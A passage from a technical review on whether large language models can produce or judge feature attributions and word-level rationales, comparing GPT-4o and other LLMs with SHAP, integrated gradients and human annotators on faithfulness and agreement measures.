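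For each text, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o went through these steps:

1. It wrote a definition of "importance".
2. It called a function that masks tokens and returns the classifier's new output, first masking every token on its own.
3. In each of ten further rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask. It had all the earlier results in its prompt and instructions to adapt to them.
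4. It revised its definition of importance in the light of the results.
5. It gave every token a positive or negative score, in batches of 20, with the full record of results still in the prompt.

The researchers tested two versions. In one, GPT-4o received only the number of tokens and the classifier's output, so it worked with numbered positions. In the other, it also received the tokens themselves and the criteria that human appraisers use to judge rigour. The researchers compared both versions with integrated gradients and with a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring tokens to save computation.

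### The area over the perturbation curve

To measure faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues masked the tokens in the order of their scores and watched the classifier's probability change. The average change is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). In its basic form, it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl[P(x) - P(x^{(i)})\bigr]$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of "rigorous" for the full text and $P(x^{(i)})$ is the probability after masking the top $i$ tokens. It resembles the comprehensiveness measure of DeYoung and colleagues, averaged over larger and larger sets of tokens. An attribution that puts the influential tokens first makes the probability fall early and gets a high average.

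Some tokens count against rigour, and masking them should raise the probability. The researchers therefore handled the two groups separately:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K_p + K_n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K_p}\bigl(P(x) - P(x^{(i)})\bigr) + \sum_{j=1}^{K_n}\bigl(P(x^{(j)}) - P(x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $K_p$ and $K_n$ are the numbers of tokens with positive and negative scores, and $x^{(j)}$ is the text without its $j$ most negative tokens.

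For example, suppose a text has a probability of 0.80 and three tokens that matter. An attribution gives "randomized" the highest positive score, "blind" a lower one, and "pilot" a negative one. Masking "randomized" lowers the probability to 0.50, and masking "blind" as well lowers it to 0.30. Masking only "pilot" raises it to 0.90. The AOPC is (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10)/3 = 0.30. If masking only "blind" gives 0.65, an attribution that ranks "blind" above "randomized" gets (0.15 + 0.50 + 0.10)/3 = 0.25. The AOPC depends only on the order and signs of the scores.

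| Method | All tokens | Tokens with positive scores | Tokens with negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with the tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o's scores are about an eighth of the others. The last column is negative because masking the tokens that supposedly counted against rigour lowered the classifier's probability that the study was rigorous. Masking the tokens that supposedly counted for rigour also lowered it, so masking any tokens probably does. A scorer that gave most tokens positive scores at random could then end up slightly above zero. The researchers don't report a random baseline, so it is hard to know whether 0.029 is better than chance.

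GPT-4o's choice of individual words looks no better. SHAP and integrated gradents both picked out terms about study design, such as "cohort", "randomized" and "blind". GPT-4o found "trial" and "randomized" when its prompt included the tokens, but both versions treated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, which contradicts the appraisal criteria and both established methods. Restricting the analysis to the 141 texts the classifier got right changed little.

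GPT-4o was also the slowest method, and it cost about $1 per text. It ran the classifier between 500 and 700 times for a text of average length. SHAP needed 86 runs for a text of 512 tokens, and integrated gradients needed 30 gradient steps.

### Why GPT-4o did so badly

Zhou and colleagues rule out several explanations. GPT-4o had more perturbation results than SHAP, so it did not lack evidence. It also defined importance sensibly and consistently, using the change in predicted probability, sometimes rescaled, in all but one of 400 runs. Reversing the signs of all its scores made the total worse, so the problem was not just swapped signs. It did about as well when given only numbered positions, so splitting words into fragments was not the problem either. They conclude that GPT-4o could not combine the masking results into numerical importance scores.

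The experiment's design suggests a narrower failure. After step 2, the prompt already contained the probability that resulted from masking each token on its own. A few lines of code could subtract each of these from the original probability to give a complete attribution. GPT-4o instead had to find the right entry among some 400 similar ones, subtract, and repeat this for every token, while later rounds added more results to the prompt. The researchers mention that GPT-4o may have trouble matching tokens to positions in a long list.

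They could check this with the data they have by computing that simple attribution from GPT-4o's own maskings and measuring its AOPC. A high value would mean that the evidence was good and GPT-4o misread it. If the value were low, masking one token in 400 would reveal little, and the choice of combinations in step 3 would also be to blame.

The result comes from testing only GPT-4o, which was more than a year old when the paper appeared. Much stronger models have since replaced it. The researchers gave it no worked examples because of the cost. They claim that the weakness is inherent in current LLMs, but a test of one LLM with two closely related prompts can't support so broad a claim.

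### Could noise in the reference explain it?

Zhou and colleagues also correlated the scores that the methods gave to the same tokens. GPT-4o's correlations with SHAP and integrated gradients were between −0.031 and 0.032. But SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at only 0.367 with each other. If the established methods agree so poorly, even a perfect attribution method might correlate poorly with them.

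How bad can be worked out under some assumptions. Let $T$ be the true importance of a token, and suppose that SHAP reports $T$ plus a random error and integrated gradients reports $T$ plus another. If the errors have the same variance and are unrelated to each other and to $T$, then

$$\text{corr}(\text{SHAP}, \text{IG}) = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(\text{error})} = 0.367$$

The errors would then have about 1.7 times the variance of the true scores. A perfect attributor reports $T$ itself, with no error of its own, so noise enters the comparison only once:

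$$\text{corr}(T, \text{SHAP}) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}} = \sqrt{0.367} \approx 0.61$$

A perfect attributor would therefore correlate at about 0.61 with each method, where GPT-4o reached 0.032 at best.

The assumption of equal noise matters little. If one method is noisier than the other, the perfect attributor's two correlations still multiply to 0.367. Since neither can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.367.

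The assumption that SHAP and integrated gradients make unrelated errors is more serious. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it. If the two methods share some errors, part of their agreement is spurious and 0.61 is too high. But for a perfect attributor to correlate at only 0.032 with both methods, true importance would have to account for about 0.1% of the variance in their scores. That is very hard to believe, because their AOPC results show that masking the tokens they rank highly changes the classifier's output.

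The two methods may also measure different things, so there may be no single $T$. Integrated gradients compares each text with an empty one, which the classifier gives an 11.7% chance of being rigorous, while SHAP uses a different baseline. An attributor could in principle disagree with both methods and still be right in some third sense, but GPT-4o's low AOPC is also evidence against this being true of GPT-4o.

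GPT-4o's own scores were also noisy, with its two versions correlating at just 0.083. Spearman's 1904 correction accounts for noise in both sets of scores by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Treating 0.367 and 0.083 as the reliabilities raises GPT-4o's best correlation from 0.032 to 0.18, but raises the average of its four correlations with the established methods only from 0.002 to 0.01. Corrected values are also unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, they ranged from 0.38 to 1.72 when the true correlation was 0.80. The correction also doesn't remove the noise from the scores a doctor would see.

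### An LLM's own choice of passages

An LLM might do better with sentences than with hundreds of word fragments. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) while evaluating MExGen, their method for attributing summaries and answers to parts of a source text. MExGen deletes passages, reruns the explained model and measures how much the output changes. To limit the number of runs, it starts with large units such as sentences and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words.

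The simplest version leaves out one unit at a time. Another, C-LIME, fits a linear model as LIME does, but deletes only a few units at once and uses 5 or 10 runs per unit instead of thousands in total. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Granite-3.3-8B summarised news articles and then ranked the numbered passages by their importance to the summary. Each LLM explained its own output without rerunning anything.

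The table gives the area under the perturbation curve for the top 20% of tokens. Despite the different name, a ranking also scores better on this metric when deleting its top passages changes the output most. The researchers measured the change either by the probability of the original summary or by BARTScore, which can be computed from the text of the new summary alone.

| Articles | Explained model | Measure of change | C-LIME | Leaving out one unit | LLM's own ranking |
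|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite | Probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite | Probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME did better than the LLM's own ranking in every row, but DeepSeek-V3 came close on the CNN/Daily Mail articles and equalled the simplest version of MExGen. DeepSeek-V3 did far better here than GPT-4o did on medical texts. The task is easier, since the LLM only has to rank a modest number of passages. Reading the text also helps, because a summary usually resembles the passages it came from.

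MExGen also had an advantage because, in each row, it computed its scores with the same measure of change that the researchers used to evaluate them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that using the same measure for both generally gives the best results. Evaluating MExGen's BARTScore rankings by probability, or its probability rankings by BARTScore, would show how much of its lead depends on this match.

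Deletion tests have a further weakness when the explained model is an LLM. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an LLM may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. If DeepSeek-V3's training data had covered a news story, deleting the key passage might leave the summary intact. The test would correctly show that the passage had little effect, but not what the summary did depend on.

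In a separate survey, 88 machine learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries. 57% thought that MExGen explained the model better when it used a text similarity measure, and 35% when it used the model's own probabilities, although the probabilities had done well on every automated measure. The practitioners also rated C-LIME above a SHAP-like variant that had performed almost identically in the deletion tests. Their impressions of faithfulness therefore depended on something the deletion tests did not measure.

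### Sentences in classroom dialogue

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with LLM rankings on transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. An expert had rated each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. The researchers trained eight small language models, such as BERT, to predict the rating, and used SHAP to find the sentences that mattered most to each model. They also had nine larger open LLMs rate the segments and list the ten most influential sentences. Then they deleted the ten sentences one by one and recorded the change in the predicted rating.

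Deleting each model's own sentences lowered the predicted rating by nearly the same amount in both approaches, an average of 0.018 points per deletion for the small models with SHAP and 0.017 for the LLMs. But these averages come from different models, and some models react more strongly than others to any deletion.

A second experiment used the same explained model and changed only the source of the sentences. The table shows the total change after ten deletions. The random figures are calculated from the reported average per deletion.

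| Explained model | SHAP's sentences | Sentences from three LLMs | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.329 | 0.019 to 0.022 | 0.082 |
| ALBERT base | 0.219 | 0.005 to 0.010 | 0.075 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | 0.049 | 0.003 to 0.007 | −0.064 |

For two of the three models, the sentences the LLMs chose had less effect on the rating than random ones. This may be because the measure keeps the sign of each change. An LLM that lists both good and bad examples of feedback would choose sentences that push the rating in opposite directions, and these changes would cancel out. Averaging the absolute changes would test this explanation. The sign does not affect how much the lists overlap, though, and SHAP and the LLMs shared only one or two of their ten sentences.

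The LLMs read only the text and had not seen how BERT behaved, so they may have chosen sentences that matter to feedback while the small models relied on something else. The small models had learned little about feedback. Their average error was between 0.96 and 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 from always guessing the median rating. SHAP was faithful to these models, but a teacher would have little reason to consult them. Nobody had marked the sentences by hand, so the study can't show whose choices a human observer would prefer.

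The sentences SHAP selected for the small models also affected the LLMs' ratings, sometimes more than the sentences the LLMs selected themselves. SHAP's sentences changed Qwen3 235B's rating by about 1.3 to 1.4 points, while the sentences the model had listed itself changed it by 0.39. Bueno and colleagues take this as evidence that the sentences SHAP selects for one model also matter to other models.

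However, most of the change came with the first deleted sentence, and the next nine added little. One sentence from a 15-minute lesson should rarely matter that much, so it is worth checking whether the original scoring run differed from the later ones in some other way. For Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three SHAP lists had less effect than its own list, and the third moved the rating in the opposite direction.

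### Computing scores instead of estimating them

An LLM that can write and run programs can compute importance instead of estimating it. Given access to the medical classifier, it could write a loop that masks the tokens, or call the SHAP software that Zhou and colleagues used. If the program were correct, it would produce SHAP's scores, with their AOPC of 0.222, whichever LLM had written it. Success would show that the LLM can program and can choose sensibly how to divide the input and what to put in place of a missing feature, but not that it can judge importance from a text, as an annotator does.

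In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested a partial version of this approach. Their system has an LLM draft an explanation in words, using tools such as SHAP, and then splits the draft into separate claims. For each doubtful claim, the LLM plans up to three tests that could prove it wrong. For example, if the draft attributes a decision to a certain feature, the system edits that feature and reruns the explained model. The system drops or rewrites claims that fail.

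The explained models were three programs that play Crafter, a survival game, each trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. To measure faithfulness, a second LLM used each explanation to predict what the program would do in edited situations, and the researchers ran the program to see whether it did. With Qwen3-32B as the explainer, the results over 41 scenarios were:

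| How the LLM produced the explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| From general knowledge, without tools | 0.14 |
| With tools such as SHAP, without testing the claims | 0.17 |
| With tools, then reconsidering the draft without new tests | 0.18 |
| With tools, then testing the claims on the explained model | 0.46 |

Reconsidering the draft had almost no effect, so the gain came from the tests. The LLM's task was also much easier than GPT-4o's task with the medical texts, because each test covers one question about one claim and the LLM doesn't have to combine hundreds of numbers.

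Kim and colleagues also show that an LLM can seem to understand a model when it is relying on general knowledge. They explained classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending, and scored the explanations on a faithfulness measure where random explanations would get 0.5. An LLM without tools scored 0.74, higher than the system that tested its claims (0.70). The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, such as the number of prior crimes. On the reoffending data, the score of the LLM without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to chance, because it was still describing a typical classifier. The system that ran tests scored 0.71 across all three datasets, about the same as before.

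The testing used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without it. It also requires a model that outsiders can query and inputs they can edit. Explanations that make a few simple claims may face easier questions in the faithfulness measure, because the second LLM derives its predictions from each explanation's own claims. The researchers also did not give the version without testing the same number of extra queries to use freely, so it is unclear whether aiming the queries at specific claims is what helps.

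## Comparing the words language models and people mark as important

The most direct way to test whether a language model can replace human annotators is to have both mark the important words in the same texts. Comparing their labels is not enough. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people and LLMs judged ethical cases and chose their reasons from fixed categories. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict about equally often, but Gemini's reasons were much further than Claude's from the ones people gave.

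An LLM can mark words to explain its own answer or to do a human annotator's usual job. In the first role, it might classify a film review as positive and then list the words that decided it. Researchers call such a list a self-explanation, and it can be faithful or unfaithful to the model that wrote it. In the second role, the LLM is given a text with a label and marks the words that justify the label. These markings don't explain any model's output, so they can only be compared with other opinions about the text.

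### Scoring the overlap

For example, a review labelled positive might contain the sentence "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and deeply moving". Ana, a human annotator, marks three of its twelve words as important ("superb", "deeply" and "moving"). An LLM marks four ("acting", "is", "superb" and "moving"). They have two words in common.

Token-level F1 combines precision, the share of the LLM's words that Ana also marked (2/4), with recall, the share of Ana's words that the LLM found (2/3). It equals twice the overlap divided by the total number of marks:

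$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2}{4 + 3} = 0.57$$

Intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that both the model and the person marked by the number that at least one of them marked, which gives 2/5, or 0.40. Cohen's kappa also counts the seven words that neither marked. Observed agreement is 9/12, or 0.75, and chance agreement is 0.58, so kappa is 0.40.

F1 does not correct for chance agreement. If Ana had marked six of the twelve words and the LLM had picked six at random, the expected F1 would be 0.5, while the expected kappa would be 0. An F1 score therefore needs a random baseline for comparison.

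Another limitation of kappa is that it needs a fixed list of units to compare. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that no such list exists when annotators can mark passages of any length and position. One measure they use is gamma, which pairs up two annotators' passages and penalises differences in position and category. Like kappa, gamma corrects for chance and equals 1 for a perfect match.

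All these measures count only whether a word is marked, so they can't test how well an LLM divides importance among the words it marks.

### Models that explain their own answers

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle had four small open-weight models classify texts and then list the words or passages that supported the answer. The models were Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or 2025. The texts were film review sentences, news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, and claims about climate change, each paired with five Wikipedia passages.

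| Text and task | Average length in tokens | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews in English: sentiment | 21 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims: supporting or contradicting evidence | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

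Brandl and Eberle also tested Danish and Italian translations of the film reviews. All four models still classified these well, but some agreed less with people about which words were important. Mistral's kappa fell to 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian.

Agreement was highest on the shortest texts, but length doesn't fully explain the differences. The four news tasks use the same collection of articles, yet agreement was up to four times as high on overtime as on vulnerability. Words such as "hours" and "day" signal overtime, while a reader has to infer vulnerability from a worker's circumstances. The climate texts are much shorter than the news articles, but agreement on them was as low as on the hardest news task. Some of these texts are vague. For example, one claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or place given, and one of its passages mentions bears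 without specifying polar bears.

People found the climate task hard too. The three annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.36, so the best model, at 0.24, reached about two thirds of the human level. If anything, the comparison favors the models, because Brandl and Eberle scored them only on passages the models had classified correctly and against the annotators' merged markings.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the words marked as important in reviews and news articles, a few at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for its correct answer fell. Self-explanations caused the steepest early fall. They did at least as well as human rationales and better than two attribution methods that use the model's internal calculations. But the test favored self-explanations and human rationales over the attribution methods. Because the first two are unordered lists,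 the researchers tried out the words in each list and masked the most damaging ones first, whereas they masked the attribution methods' words in order of the methods' own scores. When the researchers masked the self-explanations in random order, the effect was weaker. Sorting the attribution methods' top words by damage too would show how much of the self-explanations' lead comes from the sorting.

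The attribution methods also picked out different kinds of words. On the news articles, they often gave high scores to formatting and structural tokens, such as the special marker that opens a model's input, and to publishers' names, dates and web addresses. Common function words such as "the" made up 34% to 39% of the most influential tokens from human rationales, but 12% to 25% of those from attribution methods. An attribution that scores the opening marker highly may be right about the model, which needs the marker to process the text, even though no annotator would cite it as a sign of forced labour.

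In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about self-explanations. They tested older models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for some comparisons. They allowed every method the same number of words, masked all of a method's chosen words at once, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

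On two of the three tasks, the open models initially gave the same answer so often that even masking the entire input usually changed almost nothing. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task) and repeated the test. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

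| Words masked | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Words the model listed when asked | 22% |
| Random words | 28% |
| Words with the highest gradient × input scores | 46% |
| Words that people had marked | 51% |
| All words | 81% |

The model's own list did worse than random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes returned the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. Still, gradient × input scores beat the self-explanations on all nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset. Raw attention weights, a cruder attribution method, beat them on only five.

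### Marking the reasons for a given label

To compare the models with people, Fayyaz and colleagues gave each model the correct label and, as with a human annotator, asked which words justified it. The table shows F1 scores before fine-tuning, with the number of words set to match the human annotation.

| Text | Random words | Llama 3 when asked | Llama 3's gradient × input scores | GPT-4 Turbo when asked |
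|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentences | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Claims with evidence | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Biographies of medical workers | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

On claims with evidence, Llama 3 did worse than random choice at picking the words people marked. This may be because it favors meaningful words and leaves out words like "on", which random choice would sometimes include. In one example, a claim about where the Lincoln–Douglas debates took place, people marked "Alton", "on", "October" and "15", while Llama 3 chose "Alton", "October", "Illinois" and "Debates".

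Some of the disagreement was about how many words to mark. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.29 on the claims when the prompt did not specify how many words to list, and 0.43 when it did.

Newer studies compare the agreement between people and LLMs with the agreement among people. Most let annotators mark spans, which are passages of any length. Kasner and colleagues compared markings of propaganda techniques in news. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) had people and LLMs mark the evidence for a claim. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared markings of translation errors. *Universal NER v2* (2026) covers named entities, such as people and places, in 19 datasets.

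| What people and LLMs marked | Measure | Between people | Between people and LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a claim | F1 | 0.48 | up to 0.56 |
| Propaganda techniques | gamma | 0.31 | up to 0.16 |
| Translation errors | F1 | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Named entities | F1 | 0.74 | up to 0.50 |

Marking evidence is the closest of these tasks to marking the reasons for a label, and it is the only one in the table where LLMs agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. But the study had just 186 claims, and Jarolím and colleagues scored each LLM only on the items for which it returned valid passages, which may have removed harder ones. The measured agreement between people may also be too low. The two sets of human annotations came from different annotation programs, and every LLM agreed better with one set than with the other, so the programs may have led people to mark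 passages differently.

The translation study used larger and newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, but they still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. On major errors, people reached an F1 of 0.45 with each other, while the LLMs reached 0.31 to 0.43 with people. The gap was wider on minor errors, which require more delicate judgement: people reached 0.33 with each other, and the LLMs reached 0.12 to 0.17 with people.

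LLMs also have a practical problem marking passages, because they have to write out each passage again or give its position, whereas a person can highlight it with a mouse. One model in the evidence study, Mixtral 8x7B, returned invalid passages for 62% of the claims. In the translation study, at least 80% of the positions that each LLM gave did not match the text it quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues searched for the quoted words instead. An LLM attributor like the one Vitale and colleagues tested largely avoids this problem, because it receives a list of features to score.

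Low overlap doesn't always mean that the LLM is wrong. In another of their tasks, Kasner and colleagues had crowdworkers and LLMs mark errors in short texts written from data, such as weather forecasts. The researchers then checked samples of the marks by hand. They judged 45% of the crowdworkers' marks correct, although the workers had passed a qualification test, and 49.5% of the LLMs' marks, in a sample that also included propaganda. Yet the correct LLM marks overlapped with human marks of the same category on only 24% of their characters, so two annotators can evidently both be right and mark different things. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

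Savings like these have already led some researchers to let an LLM do most of the marking. Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Impact*, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to annotate 1,200 Persian social media texts, including the passages that showed why a text was harmful. Two people annotated a sample of 100, one of the researchers resolved their disagreements, and the team compared Gemini's annotations with the resulting set. They then scored eight other LLMs against Gemini's annotations. For passages that showed a text's moral framing, the models' average overlap with Gemini ranged from 29% to 56%. A low score means that a model disagrees with Gemini, and people independently annotated only one text in twelve.

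### Why people mark different words

Kalhor and colleagues compared Gemini with a version of two people's annotations in which their differences had been resolved. This makes sense if those differences were mistakes, as some differences between annotators are. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), three people marked the words that made a post hateful. Their initial agreement was between 61% and 80%, and it rose after the researchers gave them more guidance and had them annotate the posts again.

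But better instructions can't remove every difference. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 pairs of sentences. People sometimes chose the same label for different reasons, so they would appear to agree in a dataset that records only labels.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether such differences persist from one text to the next. Four people labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label in their own words. Agreement on the labels was low, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of annotators. The researchers trained a program to recognise the annotator from the label and explanation, after reducing the influence of the sentences. It named the right person 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25%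 for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by one person. Averaging would have made the four people harder to tell apart if their differences had been random slips.

This evidence comes from written explanations rather than highlighted words, and the program was partly recognising writing style. For example, one annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words like "might". The study therefore shows that annotators have stable habits, but not how far those habits affect which words they would mark.

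If people differ consistently in what they mark, merging their markings can produce an annotation that nobody made. Suppose that, in the sentence about the film, Clara marks "acting" and "superb", Dev marks "superb" and "moving", and Eva marks "acting" and "moving". Each word has two votes, so a majority vote selects all three, although nobody marked all three. An LLM that marks all three words gets an F1 of 1.0 against the merged version and 0.8 against each person, while any two people get only 0.5 against each other. The LLM would also do well on the alternative annotator test, which rewards a judge for following the majority.

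An LLM like this is useful for summarizing opinion, but it can't replace a group of annotators when someone wants to know how opinions differ, because running it again would produce the same compromise. Chen, Hong and colleagues tried to make two small LLMs imitate particular annotators. Showing the models 50 of a person's past annotations gave limited and unstable results, and training them on that person's annotations worked better.

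Researchers can also keep the variation in the human data. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare majority votes with soft rationales, which give every word a graded score based on all the annotators' markings. They trained classifiers to recognise hate speech and to pay attention to the words people had marked. On an English dataset, the best model trained on soft rationales matched the majority's words more closely than the best model trained on majority votes (an F1 of 0.68 against 0.65). On a Portuguese dataset, training on majority votes did better (0.75 against 0.66). This may be because the Portuguese annotators agreed with each other more, which left less variation to preserve, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

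Soft rationales look more like feature attributions than ordinary highlights do, because they give every word a number. But if that number is the share of people who marked the word, it doesn't measure how important any of them thought the word was. A word that everyone considers just important enough to mark would get the highest possible score.

### What a match proves

Overlap with human markings measures plausibility, and how much it reveals about faithfulness depends on the model being explained. Fayyaz and colleagues tested Llama 3 on claims with evidence, using the same texts and human markings before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, masking the words people had marked changed 1% of the model's answers, while masking random words changed 13%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 18% and 9%. An LLM that reproduced the human markings exactly would have had a perfect F1 in both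 cases, but it would have been a poor guide to which words mattered to the original model and a fairly good guide for the fine-tuned one.

Fayyaz and colleagues treat the results before fine-tuning as unreliable because the models predicted one label so often. That is a good reason not to use those results to rank attribution methods. But this bias was also how the models behaved, so a faithful attribution would have reflected it, even if that meant disagreeing with every annotator.

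The same experiments give some support to the view that a match with human markings is more than a matter of appearance. After fine-tuning, the words people had marked changed more answers than the words the model listed, for all three open models on all three datasets. On the two tasks where fine-tuning improved accuracy most, it also moved the gradient × input scores closer to the human markings. Human markings can therefore be a reasonable first guess at which words a model relies on when it does its task well. They are a worse guess in the cases where a programmer most needs an explanation, when the model is wrong or relies on a shortcut, like the classifier that recognised atheist newsgroup messages by the word "Posting".

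In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues suggest judging a model's self-explanation by whether it is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better-informed decisions. They object to measuring plausibility against a single human explanation because people explain the same decision in different ways and their expertise affects what they find convincing. For example, a layperson may accept a technical medical explanation in which a doctor would spot a mistake. Researchers could test whether an explanation is actionable by comparing how accurately and quickly people decide with and without it. In one of the paper's examples, an LLM lists the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to a doctor.

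Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a convincing explanation can lead people to act on something false, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They cite research in which people found LLMs' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and they conclude that actionability should complement faithfulness, not replace it. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh, whose value doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its answer. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an argument can be sound whether or not it played any part in the model's decision.

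The right position depends on what the reader wants to know. The doctor wants to know about the patient, and can check the listed evidence against the patient's records without knowing how the LLM works. A programmer who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know which sentences affect the coding model's output. If an attribution gives a low score to a sentence that does affect the code, the programmer may delete the sentence and get a different program, even if the score looked sensible.

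## Rating explanations that another method has produced

An LLM judge can also rate an attribution that SHAP, LIME or another method has already computed. Researchers mainly want such judges to replace user studies, in which people read explanations and rate how clear, useful or trustworthy they are. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), an early attempt, replaced the participants of a published user study with seven LLMs.

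People's opinions are the right standard for qualities such as clarity. Some researchers also ask the LLM to rate how faithful an explanation is, but faithfulness should be judged against the behaviour of the model being explained.

### Iris flowers with and without an explanation

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to distinguish two species of iris, versicolor and virginica, using four measurements of the flower. They presented each of six flowers in three ways: with LIME's scores for the measurements, with a similarity-based explanation (similar training flowers and the network's predictions for them), and with no explanation.

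The 38 human judges, mostly researchers and students, predicted the species of each flower and then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model each did the same tasks 38 times, at a setting that lets the answers vary between runs.

Wang and colleagues compared the three conditions using an F value, which is the variation between conditions divided by the variation within them. A value near 1 means the conditions differ no more than expected by chance. Here, a value above about 3.1 is significant at the 5% level.

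| Measure | GPT-4o | Mistral | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5,385 | 56.5 | 22.9 |
| Satisfaction | 6,071 | 84.5 | 28.9 |
| Completeness | 5,036 | 133.9 | 26.6 |
| Usefulness | 5,790 | 148.5 | 29.2 |
| Trustworthiness | 5,636 | 147.5 | 21.7 |
| Accuracy of the predicted species | 1.0 | 125.9 | 6.5 |

Most of the differences in ratings come from the condition with no explanation. Both LLMs rated it below the real explanations, which only required detecting that the explanation was missing. Telling LIME apart from the similarity-based explanation is harder. People's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, while GPT-4o's did on all five and Mistral's on four.

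The LLMs did not match people consistently either. GPT-4o's average ratings of LIME were statistically indistinguishable from people's, but its ratings of the similarity-based explanations differed from theirs on every quality except understandability. Mistral's ratings matched people's for the similarity-based explanations but differed for LIME, again on every quality except understandability. Even the matches are weak evidence of agreement, because a test can miss a real difference when people's ratings vary widely.

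People's accuracy with either kind of explanation differed significantly from their accuracy without one, but GPT-4o's accuracy hardly depended on the explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o failed to evaluate the explanations on this measure, though it may not have needed them. Although the judges were told to rely only on the explanation, the prompt also contained the flower's measurements and the averages for both species. In the paper's example, the petals are 5.6 cm long, exactly the virginica average, while the versicolor average is 4.3 cm. GPT-4o has probably also seen the iris data in training, since it is one of the most widely used datasets for teaching statistics.

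It is impossible to tell from these six flowers whether the judge followed the explanations, because both explanations for each flower pointed to its true species. A judge that ignored the explanations and classified the flowers itself would give the same answers. Testing the judge on flowers that the network misclassified would distinguish the two possibilities.

### Why 38 answers from one model are not 38 judges

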